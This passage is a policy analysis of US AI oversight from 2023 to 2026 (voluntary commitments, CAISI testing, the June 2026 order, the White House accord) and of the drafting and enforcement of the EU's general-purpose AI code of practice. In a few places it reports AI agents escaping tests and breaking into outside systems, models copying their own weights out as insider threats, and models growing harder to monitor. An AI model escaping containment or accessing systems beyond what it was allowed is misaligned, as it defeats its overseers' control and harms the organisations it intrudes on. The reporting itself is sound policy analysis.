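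If a 2024 IBM language model was better than any earlier IBM model but weaker than GPT-4, IBM would have had to red-team it and report on it under the September wording but not under the July wording. The July wording also left unclear whether the frontier stays where it was in July 2023 or moves with the industry. If it stays fixed, the commitments cover nearly every flagship model since then, but if it moves, they cover a new model only when it is better than every rival.

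Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

The administration presented the commitments as an interim step toward law. Biden was already preparing an executive order, and the companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that closed-door talks with companies were not enough. She argued that a wider public debate would raise issues that companies would never volunteer because those issues affected their business models. Her argument has some support in the list of commitments, which includes nothing on disclosing training data.

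In October 2023, Biden's executive order made part of the list of pledges binding by requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as the law firm Linklaters recounts. The administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) justifies the revocation on the grounds that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

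The revocation ended the reporting duty but not the promises, which the companies had made in their own names and without an end date. No federal regulations have replaced the promises, so by their own terms they still apply, though the administration that asked for them has left office. Anthropic took them off its website in early 2025, then said it still stood by them and put them back. Inflection lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024 and stopped competing to build the most capable models. Outside researchers have scored how well the companies kept their promises, and the scores vary widely.

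### Testing agreements with CAISI

In the 2023 commitments, companies promised outside testing but did not specify who should do it. In November 2023 the Biden administration created an AI Safety Institute within NIST. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and continued the testing.

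In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed too. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reports that the partnerships build on the Biden-era agreements, which officials had renegotiated. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first to beat China. Officials now wanted to understand what a powerful model meant for security before it reached the market.

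Each agreement is between one company and one agency, so the two sides can arrange it quickly and keep trade secrets private. However, CAISI cannot make a company sign, and it cannot block a release. Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in late June the White House was still pressing Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI and Google did.

### The order of 2 June 2026

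By then the White House was discussing a more general measure, an executive order on procedures for reviewing new models, according to a 4 May *New York Times* report relayed by the Star. The officials drafting it included Sean Cairncross (the national cyber director), Michael Kratsios (Trump's science adviser) and Will Scharf (the White House staff secretary), according to Raw Story's *Trump's abrupt reversal on popular AI policy caught insiders off guard*, which relays the *Washington Post*. They briefed David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI czar, who told them he could accept it.

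According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft on 20 May to a signing ceremony the following afternoon. It called the ceremony off about three hours before the start, when some of the executives were already flying in. Sacks had telephoned Trump that morning without telling the officials in charge. He reportedly passed on an industry worry that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system, slow American development and let China take the lead.

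In addition to Sacks, Trump spoke with Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). PYMNTS reports that Musk publicly disputed having pressed the administration to drop the order. Semafor reports that they found allies at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff, and that OpenAI supported the order. Most of these details come from unnamed people, but Trump said on the record that he postponed the order because he did not want anything to get in the way of the American lead over China.

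Other people close to Trump wanted more oversight. A group that reportedly included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the risks of frontier models seriously and wanted Trump to sign. Bessent had gained influence over AI policy after the arrival of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Days before the cancelled ceremony, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from the president's movement had urged Trump to make testing of advanced models mandatory.

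The May draft also drew practical objections. It let the government have a model for up to 90 days, and a company that took part would release later than one that did not. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if every developer used the full 90 days, CAISI would have about six models under review at any time, or about two with a 30-day limit. An industry source told Axios that people also wondered whether the review would stop companies from sharing a model with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests, and why the Treasury would lead the work on software vulnerabilities.

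Trump signed a revised order in private on 2 June. It is very close to the May draft, but the maximum review period fell from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. In it, BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, calls the change a minor win for the technology industry. Sacks delayed the order by twelve days, but Cooksey argues that he still lost because Trump signed practically the same document. BGR has an interest in how people see such contests, but Cooksey's reading fits the two texts.

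Most of the order is about the government's own computer networks. It also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where agencies and companies can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. One section covers the review of new models, and its details are in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American agency for electronic spying, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the government's cybersecurity agency, among others. NIST, the parent agency of CAISI, has only a consulting role in setting up the process.

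Officials use classified benchmarks to assess models' "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would therefore fall outside the definition, although the 2023 commitments had covered both risks.

A developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as banks or power grid operators. The company and the government choose these partners together, and they normally get the model before the public does. If a company planned to release a model to its partners on 1 October and to the public a month later, the government could have access from 1 September. The May draft would have allowed access from early July. The order sets only a maximum, so a company that gives the government its model two days before the partners get it also complies.

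The order includes a disclaimer that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. The May draft had the same disclaimer, so the drafters had already tried to answer Sacks's objection.

The administration argued that it was working closely with industry, unlike Biden's "top-down" approach, and the White House said it was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt the second claim, because officials could use a classified test and their role in choosing partners to favour some companies over others. They still thought the May draft's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Without an order, they argued, officials would get access to models informally, on terms that varied by case, and the government's response to the first serious AI-enabled attack would be rushed and much heavier.

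*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes two critics of the signed version. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called its voluntary character a fiction and warned that such open-ended orders give officials more ways to control how companies develop and use algorithms. Both objections can be right, because a company can legally refuse the review, which leaves the public with no guarantee that it will happen, but a company that hopes for government contracts may not feel free to refuse.

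### A framework that the public cannot read

Trump gave officials 60 days to design the review "with AI developers", and they finished by the 1 August deadline. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House presented the framework to leading companies on 4 August and that those present agreed to it. On the day of that briefing, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details, according to people who spoke to Semafor. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found in September that it was still unpublished.

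Public knowledge of the framework comes from leaks. It reportedly covers closed models that show state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks". Under the framework, companies should hand over a model that is nearly ready for launch, rather than an early version. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment where the company's own employees have limited access to it. This last condition could be the most useful part, because rules that start at public release do not cover a company's internal use of unreleased models. OpenAI agents that broke out of a test had been running partly on such a model.

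Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be outside the framework. That might help their developers catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles, but some fear that customers may prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. The framework also seems to leave out the models that US officials worry about most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

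There is a case for secrecy, because a published benchmark for hacking could help attackers, and a developer could train its model to score just below a known threshold. But those reasons apply only to the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold, not to which officials conduct the review, how long it takes or what happens to a model that does badly. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable rules, argued that the framework, like a rulebook, cannot work if only technology companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to conduct the review, where people could see and question it.

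In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the text. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that only big companies had read it and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Small developers therefore have to decide whether to opt in without being able to read the rules.

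### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The third text grew out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, as Gold (2026) first reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. The two sat next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in late September 2026. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, about principles that the executives could present at their next meeting with Trump, a White House lunch on 29 September. Zuckerberg sent round a draft before the lunch, and Huang gathered support among the guests.

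Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’* that *Politico* confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting. They described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. Two of them said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text before the lunch. Meta declined to comment to *Politico*. Everyone named in these accounts was an executive or an official, and the process took about a week. Four months earlier, Zuckerberg had reportedly helped stop the administration's own draft order.

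Six companies signed. Huang, Zuckerberg and Musk signed for their own companies, Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, where he is president. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed, so two large AI developers that also run much of the world's cloud computing have made none of the accord's promises. Both had already accepted some oversight, as they were among the first seven companies to make voluntary pledges in 2023, and Microsoft had agreed to CAISI testing in May.

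The signed document, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", has four layers. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduce most of its wording.

- **Controls:** Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers want) during training and after release. The subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also make sure its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
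- **An internal team:** Staff with the power to do so check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor:** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
- **The board:** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and sees that the company fixes what they find.

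Banks and other large firms have long organised risk this way, with separate people running the controls, checking them and reporting to the board. The clause on hacking is newer and responds to incidents that three signatories had disclosed. It is the only part of the accord that describes something a model must not do.

How firmly the companies bound themselves depends partly on the word "should". Mascellino reports that, under the accord, companies training and deploying frontier models *should* establish the four layers. The news agency ANI, whose story both Indian outlets carried, wrote that the document "mandates" them, which makes it sound stronger than it is. In technical standards, "should" usually marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement, so a company that skipped a layer could argue that it had only departed from good practice. The ending weakens that argument, because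 the signatories add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. Together, the two passages amount to a promise, but they set no date and don't describe what a finished layer looks like.

The word "intended" causes a similar difficulty. The auditor checks whether controls operate as intended, but the company decides what it intends, so a company with lax controls that work as planned would pass. Independence is also undefined. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can choose the directors who will oversee him.

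Trump defended the approach as "tremendous self-policing" by companies that understood they had to do it. On the same day he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI and said there was no second place in the race with China. According to Basu, Trump compared the accord to a constitution. Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei was more guarded, calling the accord only "a start" and telling reporters that the mechanism for addressing the risks was still under discussion. Zuckerberg also called it a start, and something the whole industry could come to.

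*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports divided views among academics. Shri Narayanan, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, thought that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia, also a computer scientist, was sceptical of putting so much trust in self-policing. He pointed to the hacking incidents and expected their consequences to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard wanted legal liability and regulation. He argued that a race among developers leads to unsafe decisions while the public bears the harm, a problem that a pledge does not solve if it leaves the race unchanged.

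The signatories wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". This did not commit them to supporting a bill, but any of the six would find it awkward to argue later that audits are unworkable.

### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

At the lunch Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the arrangement, and he promised to name its leader. By 4 October he had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Like the choice of the NSA in June, Clayton's appointment puts intelligence officials in charge of a subject that also concerns consumers, workers and scientists.

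The force met the six companies and settled dates for the four layers, which the White House published on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies, with SpaceX in place of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

| Deadline | What each company will do | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a release |
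| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How strict the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check that the company is complying | What follows if there is no meeting |

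The dates are an improvement, because from January a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company without one will have missed a public deadline. However, most of the deadlines are for setting something up rather than for results. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, give it no access to a model for a year and still meet every deadline. The last item requires even less, since a company can meet it by trying and failing to hold a meeting.

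### Speed and membership

The 2023 commitments took eleven weeks to negotiate and eventually had sixteen signatories. This breadth had some value because companies that would never build a rival to GPT-4 promised to report on their models, and the foreign governments that the White House consulted could draw on the list when they negotiated their own. But the wording had to be vague enough for companies as different as Adobe and Anthropic to accept. Because the pledge was negotiated entirely within one administration, it also had few defenders in the next. If Congress had taken part, Trump could not have revoked the reporting duty by executive order, but Congress might not have agreed on such a duty by 2025.

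In 2026, officials took about four weeks to get from the first reports of a draft order to a signature, which was fast enough to matter when new models were appearing every few weeks. But the process was so informal that a few telephone calls could stop it, and the callers were among the few people who already had access to the president. Open-weight developers had no comparable access, and the framework that followed excluded their models. It is impossible to tell whether a public comment period would have changed this. It would have added a month or two, but it would at least have made the question public before 4 August.

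The accord was the quickest of the three to be agreed, probably because it had few signatories. Musk and OpenAI's leaders have fought each other in court, and Amodei had been calling for a slowdown that other signatories opposed, yet all of them signed it. They managed this by agreeing on organisation and leaving out most of the substance, including any counterpart to the 2023 promises on watermarks, public reporting or sharing information with governments. The accord does cover auditors and boards, which the 2023 list did not mention.

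The Associated Press observed that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had previously promised them. All of the six except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Outside auditors could still find problems that the companies would have missed or not disclosed, but the companies have not set a date for completing the first audit.

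## Writing a code of practice under European Union law

The European Union passed the AI Act before it brought in the companies. The Act sets duties for "providers" of general-purpose models, meaning the companies that put them on the European market, and leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. Because the Act had already fixed the subjects the code would cover, its drafters had less freedom than the White House and the companies did. The code also matters to providers that never agreed to it, because they still have to show that they obey the Act.

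### Broad duties and a code to explain them

Article 53 of the Act sets duties on documentation, copyright and training data for every general-purpose model. It also requires providers to tell companies that build products on a model what the model can and cannot do. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk, requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity but does not specify whether a model should be safe from a disgruntled employee, a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. Article 56 therefore requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to encourage and help with codes of practice that fill in such details. A provider can rely on a code until European standards bodies produce a formal standard, which would give the provider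 stronger legal protection. Providers had a reason to take part, because the Commission could have written common rules itself if no adequate code had been ready by August 2025.

### Thirteen chairs and nearly a thousand participants

According to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the AI Office first planned to draft the code in private, but opened the process after public and political pressure. In July 2024 it invited interested organisations and experts to take part. A first consultation received 427 submissions, and nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting online on 30 September. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the participants as model providers, companies that build on their models, industry associations, civil society groups, copyright holders, academics and independent experts. Member states followed the work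 through the AI Board, a body of national representatives, and public agencies from other countries attended as observers.

Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs wrote the code, and the participants commented on it. The AI Office chose the 13 for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests. They led four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who also leads the International AI Safety Report, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance.

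Model providers also met separately with the chairs in each drafting round, starting on 23 October 2024. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justifies these meetings on the grounds that providers are the main companies the code addresses. The meetings followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. The AI Office sent general minutes to all participants, so a consumer group could learn that providers disliked a measure but not which providers.

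| Version | Published | Comments due | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 22 measures, many with open questions |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | More detail, with numerical targets |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 18 commitments, no numerical targets |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | None | 12 commitments in three chapters |

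In *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) name the G7's code of conduct and the Seoul commitments among their sources. The Seoul commitments were the source of both the idea of setting conditions for holding a model back and the exception for sensitive commercial information.

The chairs tried to make the promises measurable in the second draft, which set large providers a target of spending 10% of their research staff's hours on exploratory safety research. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) dropped all such targets and tightened the reporting duties instead. An inspector could have checked the 10% figure against timesheets, but a company could also have met it by relabelling existing work. Dropping simpler targets, such as one that security measures should protect every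 copy of an unreleased model, was probably a greater loss.

### How the security promise changed

The promise to protect model weights shows how the chairs responded to comments. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards, so nearly every guideline for advanced AI includes some version of this promise.

The first draft dealt with safety and security in a single measure and set no particular level of protection. Respondents asked for something more concrete. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gave security its own commitment and required protection "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". RAND, an American research institute, had defined five security levels for model weights. The third level should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while the fourth and fifth are meant for attacks by states. The draft encouraged but did not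 require companies to go beyond the third level if they expected states to try to steal their models. The chairs said they expected comments on the level they had chosen.

The third draft was somewhat stricter. It committed companies to meet at least the third level or an equivalent, and to reach higher levels under conditions set out in the detailed measures. It also counted AI systems that might steal or leak weights as insider threats.

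The final code no longer names a RAND level. Each company sets its own security goal, stating which attackers its protections should stop. The goal must cover outsiders who do not work for a state and insiders, including models that might copy themselves out of the company's systems. The company must then carry out a list of security measures or others that achieve the same objectives. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

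The final wording covers roughly the same kinds of attacker as the third draft, and it will not become outdated if RAND revises its levels. But under the third draft an outside auditor could have compared a company's security with a published benchmark, whereas now the auditor starts from a goal that the company wrote, as under the White House accord.

The second draft explains each revision in a short note, but the notes mention only "feedback" or "some respondents", so readers can't easily tell who wanted these changes. The request for more concrete measures could have come from companies that wanted certainty, from safety researchers who wanted strict rules, or from both. A drafter who wants the public to be able to judge lobbying should publish the comments with their authors' names and the reason for each important change.

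Later versions also added exceptions to the requirement for outside testing. In the first draft, companies would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", and the chairs asked who would be qualified to do it in such a young industry. By the third draft, a company could skip outside assessment before release if the model could "be deemed sufficiently safe". The final code requires outside evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or the company has searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

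### The three chapters of the final code

The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model. Signatories agree to keep it up to date and to give the relevant parts to the AI Office or to companies building on the model on request. Under the copyright chapter, signatories agree not to bypass paywalls when collecting data from the web, and to respect machine-readable instructions from website owners who do not want their work used for training. They also agree to try to prevent their models from reproducing protected works and to give copyright holders a contact for complaints.

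The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and is by far the longest. Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. To release it in the EU under the code, the company would go through these steps:

1. **Write a framework.** The company explains how it will assess and reduce severe risks, sets the levels of risk it will accept, and names the people responsible.
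2. **Identify the risks.** It must always examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also considers whether the model could cause other large-scale harm, including to fundamental rights.
3. **Analyse them.** Testers find out how much the model would help an attacker, using methods strong enough to bring out its full abilities. The company combines the results with other evidence, such as what similar models have done.
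4. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** It compares the results with the levels in its framework and leaves a margin for error. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and tests again, or it does not release the model.
5. **Report to the AI Office.** A model report describes the tests and safeguards and justifies the decision to release.
6. **Keep watching.** After release the company monitors the model and reports serious incidents. The deadline for a first report is two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

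Companies had already promised most of the first four steps in the Seoul commitments. The fifth is the main addition, because a public authority now receives the company's reasoning and can question it. The public sees much less of that reasoning, since signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. As under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own acceptable level of risk.

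### Complaints about the drafting

Companies and civil society groups each complained that the other had too much influence. IAPP's *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* points out that model providers made up only about 4% of the participants, though they were the ones who would have to follow the code. But participants did not settle the wording by majority vote, so their numbers mattered little. The providers' separate meetings with the drafters probably mattered more.

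Another objection in the article was that the chairs might give too little weight to providers' practical experience. This is a real drawback of choosing chairs without financial interests in the industry, because few people outside the leading companies have tested or secured a frontier model. The workshops were a reasonable way to draw on that experience without letting providers write the rules.

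Civil society groups considered the same workshops privileged access. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that other participants had far fewer chances to discuss the text with the chairs. The AI Office could reply that it shared the minutes and every participant could comment on every draft. The chairs also planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). But these were planned for the last round, when the structure of the code was largely settled.

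Time was short for everyone, but particularly for small organisations. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the period for the second included Christmas and New Year. Written submissions still fell only slightly, from 354 on the first draft to 336 on the second. The chairs had little choice at the time, because the Act required a finished code by 2 May 2025. They missed that date by ten weeks anyway, so a longer timetable from the start would have added little delay.

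Civil society groups and members of the European Parliament also objected to the content of the third draft, in which the chairs moved several risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, to a list that companies did not have to consider. The final code requires signatories to consider fundamental rights when they look for risks, but risks to those rights are not among the four that every signatory must analyse. The chairs' approach has some logic, because the Act defines systemic risk by the special capabilities of the most advanced models, and much smaller systems can also discriminate. But a company can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk to fundamental rights and analyse the matter no further.

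Large American companies most often complained that the code went beyond the Act. They had a point about outside testing. Article 55 requires adversarial testing, or red teaming, but the Act's recitals accept either internal or independent external testing. The chairs could answer that signing is voluntary, and that a company's tests of its own product are weaker evidence than an outsider's. The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission in April 2025 to oppose the draft.

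In early July 2025, the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties, arguing that the rules were unclear and overlapped. The final code came out only 23 days before the duties for general-purpose models took effect, which supports the complaint about clarity. The Commission refused to postpone those duties, but it could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year after they took effect, so companies had some time to adjust.

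### Who signed and what a signature is worth

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Mistral signed even though it had asked for a pause, and Google signed after publicly criticising the drafts.

Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules were an overreach. Neither company had changed its position by the end of July 2026, according to Soares. The safety and security chapter is the longest and most demanding, so xAI's choice suggests that safety rules were not the main obstacle for every company.

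Signing makes it easier to show compliance with the Act. The Commission and the AI Board judged the code adequate on 1 August 2025, so a signatory can point to the code's measures when the AI Office asks how it meets its duties. The Commission mainly checks whether the company is doing what it promised. However, the third draft states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

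The Commission suggests that companies that don't sign the code do a gap analysis, comparing their own measures with the code's and explaining why any differences are still adequate. If Meta tests a model only with its own staff, for example, it would have to show why those tests are as reliable as the outside evaluation in the code. xAI has to justify its own measures in this way for transparency and copyright. According to Lawfare, non-signatories can also expect more requests for information and have to answer in more detail.

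A company that refuses to sign therefore gains some flexibility, but the Commission still measures it against the code, as it does every other company. This may be why so many companies signed a text they had criticised. It also makes the drafting more important, because a weak measure would lower expectations for non-signatories too.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had four main powers over any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

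- **Information:** It can demand documents such as model reports and details of training data.
- **Evaluation:** If the documents are not enough, it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can ask for access to the source code.
- **Corrective measures:** It can require a company to obey the Act or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
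- **Fines:** The maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, by Lawfare's estimate.

The Commission can also settle a case by accepting an offer from the company under scrutiny to change its conduct and making that offer legally binding. A promise that began as voluntary would then become enforceable against that one company.

It used the first of these powers within weeks. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests two days later in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She would not name the recipients but said they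 included developers of the most advanced models. Some other developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. The safety and security chapter covers all three subjects. The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. It chose those that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal questions, which suggests that a year of cooperation had not led some companies to publish even simple documents.

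If a company does not answer a request of this kind, the Commission can issue a second one, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too.

The more serious cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

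Constantin (2026), citing Euronews in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

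On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced any fines or corrective orders under its new powers. That is not especially slow, since none of the early cases under its law on large online platforms led to a fine in the first year, although the Commission opened them within months of starting enforcement in 2023.

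Staffing may slow the AI Office down. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 enforcement staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists, and people who work with providers can report violations to the office anonymously.

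The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three AI policy nonprofits, argued in an open letter in November that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers report about themselves. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission already has the legal power to do this through its own evaluations, but it is much less certain that it has enough qualified people to evaluate several frontier models a year.

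The EU also faces American pressure. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law in the summer, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Most of the companies that would face the largest AI fines are American, so any decision on OpenAI or Anthropic could become part of a trade dispute.

The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so lawyers whom Constantin cites doubt that the Act covers them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission may have an easier case against OpenAI, whose agents were running only partly on an unreleased model, because it could say that the Act already applied to the rest.

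Both companies signed the safety and security chapter, in which they promised to assess and reduce risks during development as well as after release. But the code only explains duties in the Act and cannot add new ones. If the lawyers are right about the exemption, the Commission could not fine either company for breaking its promise about development.

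## Deciding how much say companies have in the drafting

The companies that know advanced AI systems best also gain most from weak rules, which creates a dilemma for anyone organising the drafting of a guideline. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance look for expertise, but the dominant technology companies that supply it have a stake in the rules.

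Giving companies a say in drafting risks regulatory capture, which *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) defines as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a rule that benefits the public isn't capture even if companies successfully lobbied for it, and neither is a bad rule that officials wrote without industry influence. In the original theory, from 1971, established firms supported strict rules, such as licences, to keep new competitors out. Researchers now also count cases in which companies weaken or block rules.

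### The cases for closeness and for distance

Companies can often tell whether a rule will work. If a draft required an outside evaluation of every new version of a model, a developer that updates its model weekly would need 52 evaluations a year. Its engineers would probably point this out and suggest testing only after large changes. Companies that helped with the wording are also more likely to sign, and they can't easily complain later that the text is unworkable. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought companies may sincerely want regulation to work, since badly designed rules are bad for business.

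The drafting would not be neutral even without AI companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, and that many other groups could try to sway a central AI regulator. Lawyers, media companies, schools and the health care industry all have income or jobs to protect from AI.

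Experience with other industries is part of the case for keeping companies at a distance from drafting. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a "deny and delay" playbook, in which industries such as tobacco and fossil fuels promoted biased science and said there was not yet enough evidence to act. Companies can also gain from more honest participation. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know far more than officials. The staffer also suggested that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into rules, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up.

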